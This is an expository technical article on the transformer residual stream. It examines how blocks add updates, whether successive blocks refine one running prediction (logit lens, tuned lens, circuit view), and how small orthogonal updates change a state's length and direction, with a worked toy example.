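# The transformer residual stream as a sum of refining blocks: update size, update direction and unfamiliar inputs

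## What is the residual stream, and in what sense is it a sum?

The residual stream is the running vector that a transformer keeps for each position in its input. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, are stacks of blocks, often several dozen. Each block computes a vector and adds it to the stream, whereas an older kind of network would have replaced the old vector with a new one. After the last block, the stream equals its starting vector plus everything the blocks added.

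For most models in use, this sum is exact. It has encouraged the view that the blocks refine one running estimate of the answer, but that hypothesis needs its own evidence, because the sum alone puts very few limits on what the blocks compute.

### From tokens to a prediction

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, in a table. The width d runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding is h₀, the first state of the stream at the token's position.

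Every block then applies two sublayers. The attention sublayer is the only place where information moves between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted average of their linearly transformed states, and maps the result back to d numbers. The MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width d. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

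Sublayers train badly on inputs of wildly varying scale, so transformers normalise. LayerNorm subtracts from a vector v the mean μ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned gain γ and bias β, entry by entry:

LayerNorm(v) = γ · (v − μ)/σ + β

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that in LayerNorm, subtracting the mean projects v onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), and dividing by the standard deviation then places it on a sphere of radius √d. RMSNorm, which many recent models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In both cases, the sublayer receives a direction but almost no information about the length of v.

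The unembedding matrix turns the last state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### The pre-norm block, unrolled

Most current models normalise the input of each sublayer and leave the stream itself alone. The name for this arrangement is pre-norm. For block k it reads:

aₖ = Attnₖ(Norm(hₖ₋₁))

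mₖ = MLPₖ(Norm(hₖ₋₁ + aₖ))

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

(The attention sublayer also takes in the normalised states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) Write Δₖ = aₖ + mₖ for the block's whole update. Substituting each line into the next, for a model with n blocks, gives

hₙ = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) derives the same sum for image-recognition networks and contrasts it with a "plain" network, where the final vector is, ignoring nonlinearities, a product of matrices applied to the input. Because the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues split it into a contribution from the embedding and one from every attention head and MLP. Their formula omits the final normalisation, which rescales all the contributions by a common factor that depends on the whole sum.

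The norm of a vector, ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + …), is its length. The token norm is the norm of the stream at one position. The relative update size r is the norm of an update divided by the norm of the state it is added to. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and 0 when they are perpendicular, or orthogonal.

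Suppose a toy model has d = 4 and two blocks, each with a single-neuron MLP and no attention. Its RMSNorm has no gain, so it rescales any nonzero vector to length √4 = 2. The embedding h₀ = (3, 4, 0, 0) has norm 5, and RMSNorm turns it into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). The neuron in block 1 takes the second entry, subtracts 0.6 and applies ReLU, which gives 1. The block writes this value along the third axis, so Δ₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0). The update is orthogonal to h₀, r is 0.2, and the new state h₁ = (3, 4, 1, 0) has norm √26, or about 5.10.

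Block 2 receives the normalised state (1.18, 1.57, 0.39, 0). Its neuron takes the third entry, 0.39, and the block writes that amount along (−1, 0, 0, 2), so Δ₂ = (−0.39, 0, 0, 0.78). The dot product of Δ₂ with h₁ is −1.18 and their norms are 0.88 and 5.10, which makes the cosine −0.26. The final state is

h₂ = (3, 4, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) + (−0.39, 0, 0, 0.78) = (2.61, 4, 1, 0.78)

with norm 4.94. The second update points partly against the state, and the state ends up slightly shorter than it was before.

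### Where the plain sum fails

The original transformer of 2017 and BERT, Google's language model of 2018, use post-norm, which normalises the stream itself after each addition, so the new state is Norm(h + Sublayer(h)). In the toy model, normalising the stream after block 1 would turn (3, 4, 1, 0) into (1.18, 1.57, 0.39, 0). The embedding's contribution would become (1.18, 1.57, 0, 0), and the next normalisation would rescale it again.

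A sum of a kind survives. Suppose that two post-norm sublayers produce outputs u₁ and u₂ and that their normalisations divide by s₁ and s₂. Leaving gains, biases and means aside, the result is

h₀/(s₁s₂) + u₁/(s₁s₂) + u₂/s₂

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, worked out the full sum for BERT, in which each output is scaled by the gains and divisors of its own LayerNorm and of every later one. Their reconstruction matched BERT's actual vectors to within 10⁻⁷. They measured each term's share of the state by its dot product with the total, scaled so that the shares add up to 1. The embedding's share dominates at first and falls to 0.045 at the last layer. They warn that the terms are not independent, since the divisors depend on the size of earlier states. In post-norm, the weight on an early update therefore varies from token to token with everything that comes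 after it.

Pre-norm became the usual choice because it made training easier. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that a freshly initialised post-norm model has large expected gradients near its output, so training has to begin with a very small learning rate and raise it gradually. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model scored 8.45 BLEU without this warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models could be trained without the warm-up. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes pre-norm as a prevalent choice and post-norm as superseded in modern transformers. However, nothing in a pre-norm block limits the stream's own length, so the token norm can grow with depth.

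A third placement normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, use that name for models built this way, including Google's Gemma 2 and the open model OLMo 2. Each sublayer's normalised output is added directly to the stream, so the stream is still a sum.

Two large open models of 2026 depart further from a plain sum. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the stream at each position consists of several parallel vectors, and every layer mixes them with a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses "attention residuals", according to Kimi's announcement. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula: a layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with weights computed by comparing each one with the layer's learned query vector. A version that uses fewer resources adds outputs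 together within groups and applies the learned weights to the group totals. Raschka points out in *attention residuals* that a standard transformer gives every earlier update a weight of 1. Results that rely on the unrolled sum need rechecking before anyone applies them to either model.

### The stream as a shared channel

In the toy model, block 2 responded to a number that block 1 had left on the third axis, though the two blocks had no direct connection. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this more generally, treating the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each sublayer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the state by an input matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector produced by an output matrix.

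"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses the term "virtual weights" for the product of one sublayer's output matrix and a later sublayer's input matrix. Virtual weights measure how much the later sublayer picks up of what the earlier one wrote. In the toy model, this product is 1. If block 1 had written along the fourth axis instead, the product would be 0 and block 2's neuron would not have activated.

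Since the stream has many dimensions, different pairs of sublayers can use different subspaces of it. An attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. What a sublayer writes stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it by writing the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. They expect room in the stream to be scarce because, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of two language models, supports the idea that layers communicate through subspaces. It found features in low-dimensional subspaces of the stream where early layers write and later layers read.

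The mathematics is simplest for the models that Elhage and colleagues analysed in detail, which had at most two layers and no MLPs. Their main argument leaves out normalisation, but in an appendix they show that every part of LayerNorm except the division can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The division rescales everything passing through it by a factor that varies with the input. They offer no similar simplification for MLPs, because the nonlinear function prevents the matrices from being multiplied together.

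### Hewitt's objection

Elhage and colleagues also wrote that the stream has "a deeply linear structure", a phrase others have since repeated. John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objects to it in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, where he asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in.

Hewitt grants that the residual stream is linear in one sense. If the sublayer outputs are the columns of a matrix, multiplying that matrix by a vector of ones gives the state. But he argues that this doesn't help researchers. When people try to steer a model's behaviour, they may add a vector v to the stream in the middle of the model. If the stream were linear in a useful sense, the final state would shift by v, or by some simple function of v. But every later sublayer now receives a different input and computes a different output, which changes the columns of the matrix.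 Hewitt attributes this mostly to the MLPs and the normalisation, and partly to attention, which also draws on other positions.

Subtracting an update from the final sum can badly mispredict the effect of removing it from the running model. In the toy model, subtracting Δ₁ leaves (2.61, 4, 0, 0.78), but removing it during the run gives (3, 4, 0, 0), because block 2 then reads zero on the third axis and writes nothing. Doubling Δ₁ does not double Δ₂ either. Block 2's neuron rises from 0.39 to 0.74, not 0.78, because normalisation shrinks the longer state more. The departure from linearity is also substantial in trained models. When Mickus and colleagues fitted the best linear map from input to output for each of BERT's MLPs, on almost 900,000 tokens, it left between 30 and 60 percent of the variance unexplained.

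Hewitt then points out that the states of a network without skip connections (the paths that carry the old state forward to the addition) are also linear in the outputs of its layers. Each state is a sum in which the most recent layer has a weight of 1 and every earlier layer has a weight of 0. This sum is trivial, but if it is enough to make a transformer "deeply linear", then every neural network is deeply linear.

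He also rejects the description of sublayers as reading and writing linearly. An MLP begins with a matrix multiplication, but starting with a linear step does not make a function any more linear. He argues that writing is not linear even in the sublayer's own neurons, because a normalisation follows them. This is true of Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 but not of a plain pre-norm MLP, whose last operation is the output matrix, so his objection to linear writing applies less widely than he claims.

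Hewitt does not deny that additive interventions often work. He allows that skip connections may make it easier for training to find functions that use the stream additively, and he accepts that the log-probabilities are, up to a normalising constant, linear in the last layer. He asks only that methods such as steering, or the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding to an intermediate state, be justified by their results rather than by the architecture. This seems right. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) still teaches that the additive form justifies a linear decomposition of the output. The additive form does justify this as a record of what each block contributed on a given run, but the record does not show what the model would have done without one of those contributions.

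### What the skip connection adds

The argument from the trivial sum shows only that being expressible as a sum is nothing special. The weights can still matter, since weights that are all one are very different from weights that are all zero except for a one at the end.

One difference is an identity path. In a pre-norm transformer the final state equals hₖ plus later updates, so its derivative with respect to hₖ is the identity matrix plus whatever the later blocks contribute. A change at block k reaches the end directly as well as through the blocks, and in training the error signal travels back the same way. The plain network has only the product of its layers. He and colleagues tested how much this matters on a 110-layer image network with 54 skip connections. The intact network misclassified 6.61 percent of test images. Without the skips, training failed, which they defined as an error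 above 20 percent. It also failed when they merely halved the signal on every skip, and the arithmetic suggests why: 0.5 multiplied by itself 54 times is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Replacing the skips with learned linear maps raised the error to 12.22 percent, even though such a map could have learned to be the identity. The training error rose as well, so they blame the difficulty of optimisation and not any lack of expressive power. (These networks applied a ReLU to the stream after each addition, so the derivation fits them only approximately.)

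The other difference is a coordinate system that persists through the model. In a plain network one can rotate the vector that passes between layers 5 and 6, undo the rotation in layer 6's input matrix, and leave the network's behaviour exactly as it was. One can do the same with a different rotation at layer 20. The axes at the two depths therefore have no fixed relation, and a cosine between a vector at layer 5 and one at layer 20 would mean nothing. In a residual stream this trick fails, because the skip connection carries h₅ unrotated into the next addition. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can still rotate the stream, provided one rotates all the matrices that touch it. That is a single rotation for the whole model, and it leaves every cosine between states and updates, at whatever depth, unchanged. (LayerNorm complicates this slightly, since subtracting the mean singles out one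 direction. RMSNorm does not, once its gains merge into the matrices that follow.)

So it makes sense to ask whether blocks 5 and 20 push the stream in the same direction. However, the architecture does not require a direction to mean the same thing at both blocks. A block in between can erase the information stored along a direction, and a later block can use that direction for something else.

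## Do successive blocks refine one running prediction?

The refinement hypothesis, also known as iterative inference, holds that a transformer forms an estimate of its output early on and that each later block improves it. Stated this loosely, it is hard to refute, because any network that ends in a good prediction has improved something along the way. A falsifiable version makes three claims. First, one can read the state after any block as an estimate of the output. Second, each block moves that estimate toward lower loss, which is −log of the probability the estimate gives to the correct next token. Third, neighbouring blocks represent the estimate in the same way, so the same method can read it after both.

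In language models, the last blocks fit this description fairly well. Many earlier ones seem to prepare material that the unembedding cannot yet read.

### Origins in image networks

The idea comes from work on ResNets, image classifiers with skip connections. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, wanted to explain why removing or reordering blocks of a trained ResNet does little harm. If each block built a new level of abstraction on the last one, either change should do serious damage. They proposed that blocks are grouped into stages, and that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features, roughly at first and then more precisely. Let A be the value a feature finally settles on and aₖ its value after block k. They require aₖ − A to average zero over many inputs, which implies that each block's update to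 the feature also averages zero.

On 5,000 images, the average error in a 50-layer ResNet was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The shrinking is weaker evidence of refinement than it looks, because a sum of random, unrelated steps also gets closer to its endpoint with every step as fewer steps remain. In Greff and colleagues' account, the blocks estimate the features of their own stage, which is quite different from estimating the network's output.

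Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, tied the idea to the loss. Let L(h) be the loss that results from applying the final classifier directly to a state h, and let ∇L(h) be its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. For a small update,

L(hₖ) ≈ L(hₖ₋₁) + Δₖ · ∇L(hₖ₋₁)

Applying this block after block gives

L(hₙ) ≈ L(h₀) + Δ₁ · ∇L(h₀) + … + Δₙ · ∇L(hₙ₋₁)

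Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do so by making the dot products negative, so that each update points partly downhill. But training acts on the sum of the dot products, so one block could still move uphill if the others more than made up for it. The approximation also breaks down for large updates.

In four ResNets trained on small photographs, the average cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block, most strongly for the later ones. In two of the four networks, the early blocks changed the state drastically, and these networks failed without them. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks learn new representations and later blocks refine them. The refinement mostly affected borderline images, where a small shift in probability would flip the answer, and it slightly worsened the loss on images that the network already classified correctly.

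If late blocks all do the same kind of refining, they should be able to share one set of weights. Sharing them naively made the network worse. With separate normalisation parameters for each repetition, a 110-layer network with shared weights misclassified 6.62 percent of test images, compared with 6.99 percent for an ordinary 38-layer network of the same size and 6.13 percent for a 110-layer network without sharing. Repeating a block therefore helps, but less than having distinct blocks. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, had more success with transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Their model applies a single block repeatedly and performs about as well as a six-block original, with a fifth of the parameters. However, they trained it to loop, so the six-block original may work differently.

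*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compares updates with gradients in language models. In every block of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 blocks, the cosine between the two was negative at least 95 percent of the time and never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. This alignment is far stronger than chance would produce, because the researchers joined the vectors for all positions into one of over eight million dimensions, where only 5 percent of random pairs have a cosine below −0.0006. But even at a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25 percent of the update's squared length lies along the gradient.

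The choice of gradient also matters. The derivation requires the gradient of the loss the network would have if it predicted directly from the current state. Backpropagation instead gives the gradient of the final loss through all the later blocks, and any useful block's update would have a negative cosine with that gradient, whatever the block does. To first order, the negative sign means only that removing the update would raise the final loss. In the early stages of Jastrzębski and colleagues' multi-stage ResNets, the state has the wrong dimensions for the classifier, so only the backpropagated gradient exists there.

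### The logit lens

A more direct test is to stop the model partway and look at its prediction. The blogger nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The method, called the logit lens, takes the state after some block, applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies by the unembedding matrix and converts the resulting logits to probabilities. This amounts to setting all later updates to zero.

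In a GPT-2 model with 48 blocks, the intermediate distributions converged gradually on the final one and often came close to it well before the end. Early guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". The input token mostly disappeared from the readout after the first block. Nostalgebraist suggested that skip connections make it easy for a model to keep the same coordinates throughout, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one. Some predictions did not converge gradually. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last blocks.

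The toy model from the previous section shows how such readings can mislead. Suppose its vocabulary has two tokens, X and Y. X's logit is the first entry of the normalised state, and Y's logit is four times the fourth entry. The logit lens gives Y a probability of 0.23 at the embedding, 0.24 after block 1 and 0.55 after block 2. If Y is correct, the loss falls at every block, from 1.46 to 1.45 to 0.59, as the hypothesis requires. But block 1 wrote only along the third axis, which the unembedding does not use, and the tiny improvement after it is a side effect of normalisation. Block 1 mattered because it switched on the neuron in block 2, and without block 1 the probability of Y would have stayed at 0.23.

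The logit lens fails outright on several other models. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top guess was often the input token itself. The lens also had a systematic bias, whereas a good forecaster's successive estimates should not drift in a predictable direction. In most layers of GPT-Neo, the lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the model's final average by 4 to 5 bits, so one could predict which tokens the later blocks would promote without looking at the text.

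### The tuned lens and its critics

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, corrects the state before decoding it:

TunedLensₖ(h) = LogitLens(Aₖh + bₖ)

For each block, the lens has a matrix Aₖ and a vector bₖ, fitted so that the decoded distribution comes as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The vector stands in for the average of the later updates, and the matrix corrects for changes in how the model represents information at different depths. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true next token, training does not reward the lens for extracting information that the model ignores.

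The tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and with much less bias. Its predictions tended to improve smoothly from block to block. An experiment on Pythia 410M also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. When directions were erased one at a time from the state at layer 18, those that mattered most to the lens were generally those that mattered most to the model (a rank correlation of 0.89).

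However, fitting a new map for each block means dropping the claim that the blocks share a representation. Any network that builds useful features step by step would produce the same improving curve. An image classifier might detect edges, then curves, then eyes and then faces, and decoders fitted to successive layers would become more accurate, though no layer contained a preliminary answer. In the toy model, a map fitted after block 1 could learn to predict Y from the value on the third axis before any part of the model has turned that value into a prediction.

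One can test whether blocks share a representation by fitting a map to one block and using it on another. When Belrose and colleagues did this in Pythia 12B, the loss rose only modestly between nearby blocks and more between distant ones. Neighbouring blocks therefore largely share a representation, as the hypothesis says, but it changes slowly with depth and is not the same throughout the model. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that in their table-reading transformers, classifiers trained on the states at one depth worked better on later states than on earlier ones. Later blocks apparently keep what earlier ones wrote and add to it.

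A newer method, the Jacobian lens, computes how small changes in an intermediate state would change the final state at the same position and later ones, averages these derivatives over many prompts, and applies the unembedding, without fitting anything to the model's output (*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, 2026). *U-Space* (2026) points out that the logit lens treats the remaining blocks as if they did nothing, whereas the Jacobian lens replaces them with their average linear effect. The Jacobian lens therefore shows what later blocks tend to make of a state, which may not be a prediction that the state already contains. For this reason, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which examines how close each state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, keeps to the logit lens. The refinement hypothesis concerns the same closeness, so the failures of the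 logit lens are evidence against it even where a fitted lens succeeds.

### Does the loss fall from block to block?

Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, measured the loss directly. They had GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, predict the last word of 330 English idioms and applied the logit lens after each block. The median loss on the correct word fell almost monotonically, both for idioms the model completed correctly and for those it got wrong. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, though the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The median could also fall gradually even if each correct word became likely in one sudden jump, at a depth that varied from idiom to idiom.

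They also measured uncertainty by the loss on the word the model itself chose. It averaged 0.43 for right answers and 1.91 for wrong ones, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this figure comes from the last block alone, where the loss is just −log of the top word's probability. It confirms that the model is less confident when it is wrong, but gives no evidence about how the prediction formed.

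Later blocks can also make an answer worse. When Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts with incorrect worked examples, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. This may not contradict the refinement hypothesis, because another wrong answer is a likely continuation after a series of wrong answers. The later blocks may be lowering the next-token loss while moving the prediction away from the correct answer. That explanation is less convincing when the task is counting characters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to trace where later layers suppress the correct answer in that task.

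### Phases of prediction

The first and last blocks behave differently, so blocks do not refine an estimate in the same way throughout. In *Transformer Stages*, Kowshik and Loftus (2024) summarise a study of five language models by Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that distinguishes four stages. The first blocks join tokens into words and names. The next build up features of the text, later ones turn these features into candidate predictions, and the last suppress what is irrelevant and adjust the model's confidence. On this account, only the last two stages work on predictions.

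*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess from the start. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens account for over 75 percent of the tuned lens's top predictions after the first block, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later blocks overturn about 80 percent of these early predictions. However, the lens might favor common tokens even if the model has made no guess, because any decoder may fall back on them when a state holds little information about what comes next. Gupta and colleagues reduced the most common token's influence on the lens's training by a factor of 1,000, and it still dominated. This rules out one source of bias, but not the possibility that the early state merely lacks information.

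They also ran an experiment that didn't use a lens. While the model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D, they replaced its state at the answer position with the state from a different task, where the answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter if they did this in an early block, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it in a later one. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens's top guesses had narrowed to the valid options, so here the lens tracked a real change in the computation. In ordinary text, words such as "the" typically reached the top of the lens's ranking around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20.

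Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, fitted tuned lenses to eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tracked how the directions that matter most to the lens change from one block to the next, and divided each model into three phases:

- In the first fifth of the blocks, the tuned lens's top token matches the model's final one at roughly 20 to 35 percent of positions. The logit lens manages about 1 percent.
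- Over the middle three fifths, the tuned lens climbs to about 56 percent, while the logit lens stays between 3 and 10 percent.
- Only in the last fifth does the logit lens reach 30 to 50 percent.

Deeper models have a longer middle phase, while the other two stay about the same length. The number of phases depends partly on the method, which looks for one boundary in each half of the model and so would find three phases in any curve with a single hump. The tuned lens's accuracy also rises smoothly across both boundaries. But the gap between the two lenses does not depend on where the boundaries are placed. For most of the model's depth, the state contains information about the next token in a form that the unembedding cannot use.

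Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, offers a reason. If the information that attention averages lay along the directions that the unembedding reads, averaging would mix the predictions at different positions. Oskin tested this on 12-block models of about 125 million parameters by rotating the vectors that attention averages. Rotating them 10° toward the output directions raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The difference almost vanished when each position kept its own rotated vector, with no averaging.

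In these models, the final prediction ranked first and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average. At 39 percent of positions, this happened only in the last layer. The best-fitting rotation accounted for only 38 percent of the change that the late blocks made to the state, and most of the rest was new material, so these blocks did more than turn an existing answer toward the output directions. If larger models work the same way, much of what a tuned lens decodes at middle depth is material that later blocks will use to compute the answer, rather than a finished estimate in other coordinates. Oskin also trained models in which every block had to be readable through the unembedding, and these matched ordinary models on standard benchmarks. This suggests that a transformer can keep a readable running estimate, although ordinary training does not make it do so.

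### Gradient descent on the examples in the prompt

A stricter version of the hypothesis specifies the algorithm that the layers run. Brothers and colleagues connect their work to a 2023 paper by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, which relates learning from examples in a prompt to gradient descent. Suppose that the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and then a query x, and that a linear model W predicts Wx. One gradient step of size η on the squared error over the examples changes the prediction for the query by

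η Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

This is a sum over earlier positions, weighted by dot products with the query. An attention layer without its softmax computes this kind of sum, so each layer in a stack of them could take one gradient step.

The loss here is the error on the examples in the prompt, not the next-token loss in Jastrzębski and colleagues' argument, so the negative cosines in Pythia are not evidence for this version. Testing it would require looking for the errors yᵢ − Wxᵢ in the states and checking whether each layer shrinks them. The algebra shows what attention can compute, but a language model trained on ordinary text may do something else.

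### The circuit view

The rival account is that blocks do distinct jobs and pass intermediate results to one another. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) credits Elhage and colleagues with finding its best-known example, the induction head, in attention-only models. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, so that B is a good prediction for the next token. At B's position, a head in an early block copies in the information that the preceding token was A. At the second A, a head in a later block uses that information to attend to B's position and raises B's logit. The first head's update therefore helps the prediction at the second A but not the prediction at its own position.

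The algebra of the stream allows long chains of this kind. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses a model in which the state after two heads is a sum of eight embeddings, one for each of four tokens and one for each of their positions. Each embedding has its own subspace, and a third head could use any of them. Specialised heads also appear in models trained on ordinary text. Kowshik and Loftus describe a study of prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. Strengthening two attention weights in GPT-2 small, or three in Pythia 6.9B, raised how often the model still output the fact from 4 percent to 50 percent. Such a large effect from so few weights is hard to explain if every block makes its own small correction to a common estimate.

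Rezaei Balef and colleagues call the two hypotheses "non-competing", and a circuit can certainly end in a small improvement to a prediction, but the hypotheses have different implications for individual blocks. Swapping or repeating blocks should do little damage if they refine a common estimate, but more if one depends on an earlier block's output, although backup mechanisms can blur this contrast. For a single token, refinement implies a series of small gains, while a circuit may produce nothing readable until its last step and then the whole answer at once, as with "plasma".

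One can also compare a block's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the logit lens's reading across the block, and the total effect is the change in the final prediction when one removes the block's update. If the block refines an estimate, the two should be similar. In the toy model, block 1 has a direct effect of less than 0.01 on Y's probability and a total effect of 0.32. A lens alone cannot reveal such a gap because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the logit lens is correlational and does not test what role the decoded tokens play in the computation. Oskin's experiment did intervene, and its result resembles the one for block 1. Attention's updates point almost at right angles to the final logits at every depth, yet disturbing what attention averages can greatly damage the prediction.

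## What does adding a small, nearly orthogonal update do to a vector?

The relative update size r and the update-to-state cosine c determine how much an update changes the state's length and direction. If r is 0.2 and the update is orthogonal to the state, the state grows 2 percent longer and turns by about 11 degrees. A few dozen steps like this can leave the state almost at right angles to where it began, even though each state is nearly the same as the one before.

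### A single step

Let h be the state before a block and Δ the block's update, so that ‖Δ‖ = r‖h‖ and h · Δ = rc‖h‖². Multiplying out the squared length of the sum gives

‖h + Δ‖² = ‖h‖² + 2(h · Δ) + ‖Δ‖² = ‖h‖²(1 + 2rc + r²)

The new norm is therefore ‖h‖√(1 + 2rc + r²). The state-to-state cosine, which compares the stream before and after the block, is

cos(h, h + Δ) = (1 + rc)/√(1 + 2rc + r²)

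With r = 0.2 and c = 0, the root is √1.04, or about 1.02, so the norm grows by 2 percent and the vector turns by 11.3 degrees (a cosine of 0.98). Block 1 of the toy model made this update, which raised the norm from 5 to 5.10. For small orthogonal updates, the growth is roughly proportional to r² and the angle to r, so halving r to 0.1 cuts the growth to about a quarter (0.5 percent) and the angle to about half (5.7 degrees).

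The norm stays constant only if c = −r/2, so the update must point slightly backwards. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that successive updates are unlikely to do this consistently in a high-dimensional space. That is true of random updates, but a trained block could learn to do it.

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split the update into a parallel component αh, where α = rc, and a perpendicular component Δ⊥:

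h + Δ = (1 + α)h + Δ⊥

The parallel component rescales the state and the perpendicular component turns it. Since pre-norm sublayers receive almost no information about length, the parallel component affects them only indirectly, by changing how far later updates can turn the state. A model should therefore tolerate changes to the parallel component better than changes to the perpendicular one. He, Zhang and Yan tested this by rescaling each component throughout Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Removing the perpendicular component raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by tens of thousands for attention outputs and by millions for MLP outputs. Rescaling the parallel component did far less harm, although the MLPs tolerated it only within a narrow range.

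The same update also turns a short state more than a long one. An orthogonal update of length 1 turns a state of length 5 by 11.3 degrees, but a state of length 50 by 1.1 degrees. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a pre-norm sublayer cannot adjust its output to compensate for the state's length.

### Three different cosines

Researchers report three kinds of cosine for the residual stream, and their values can be far apart. In block 2 of the toy model:

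- The update-to-state cosine, between Δ₂ and h₁, is −0.26.
- The state-to-state cosine, between h₁ and h₂, is 0.985.
- The update-to-update cosine, between Δ₁ and Δ₂, is exactly 0.

The state-to-state cosine is close to 1 whenever r is small, whatever the direction of the update. For r below 1, its lowest possible value is √(1 − r²), which it reaches when c = −r. With r = 0.2, that minimum is about 0.98. A high cosine therefore does not show whether the update is orthogonal to the state.

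Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, nevertheless use this cosine to decide which layers a model can do without. Their Block Influence score is 1 minus the average state-to-state cosine, and they take a low score to mean that a layer contributes little. For small r, the score is approximately

r²(1 − c²)/2

This score is half the squared relative length of the perpendicular component. The squaring makes modest updates look negligible. An orthogonal update a tenth as long as the state scores only 0.005. In an appendix, Men and colleagues show that in a randomly initialised pre-norm model, the similarity between consecutive states approaches 1 with depth, because the state grows while the updates stay about the same size. They suggest from this that deep layers may matter little. But the derivation would hold whatever those layers computed, so it isn't evidence that they are redundant.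 Men and colleagues also removed the layers, which is a much better test.

Similarly, *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) calls a run of late layers with state-to-state cosines above 0.95 "idle layers". An update orthogonal to the state gives a cosine of 0.95 when r is 0.33, so a block could add an orthogonal vector almost a third as long as the state and still count as idle.

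*Deja Vu* (2023) found a cosine of about 0.99 between consecutive states from the second layer on in the largest model of the open OPT family, which has 175 billion parameters. The cosine between state and update was close to 0 in the OPT models plotted. The paper attributes both results to the state being much longer than the update. This explains only the high cosine between consecutive states, because shortening an update does not change its angle to the state.

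In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) demonstrated the problem with an artificial 32-layer stream whose updates were all orthogonal to one another. They measured the similarity of adjacent layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a whole set of inputs is arranged at two depths. The average similarity stayed between 0.911 and 0.9999 when they varied update size 500-fold.

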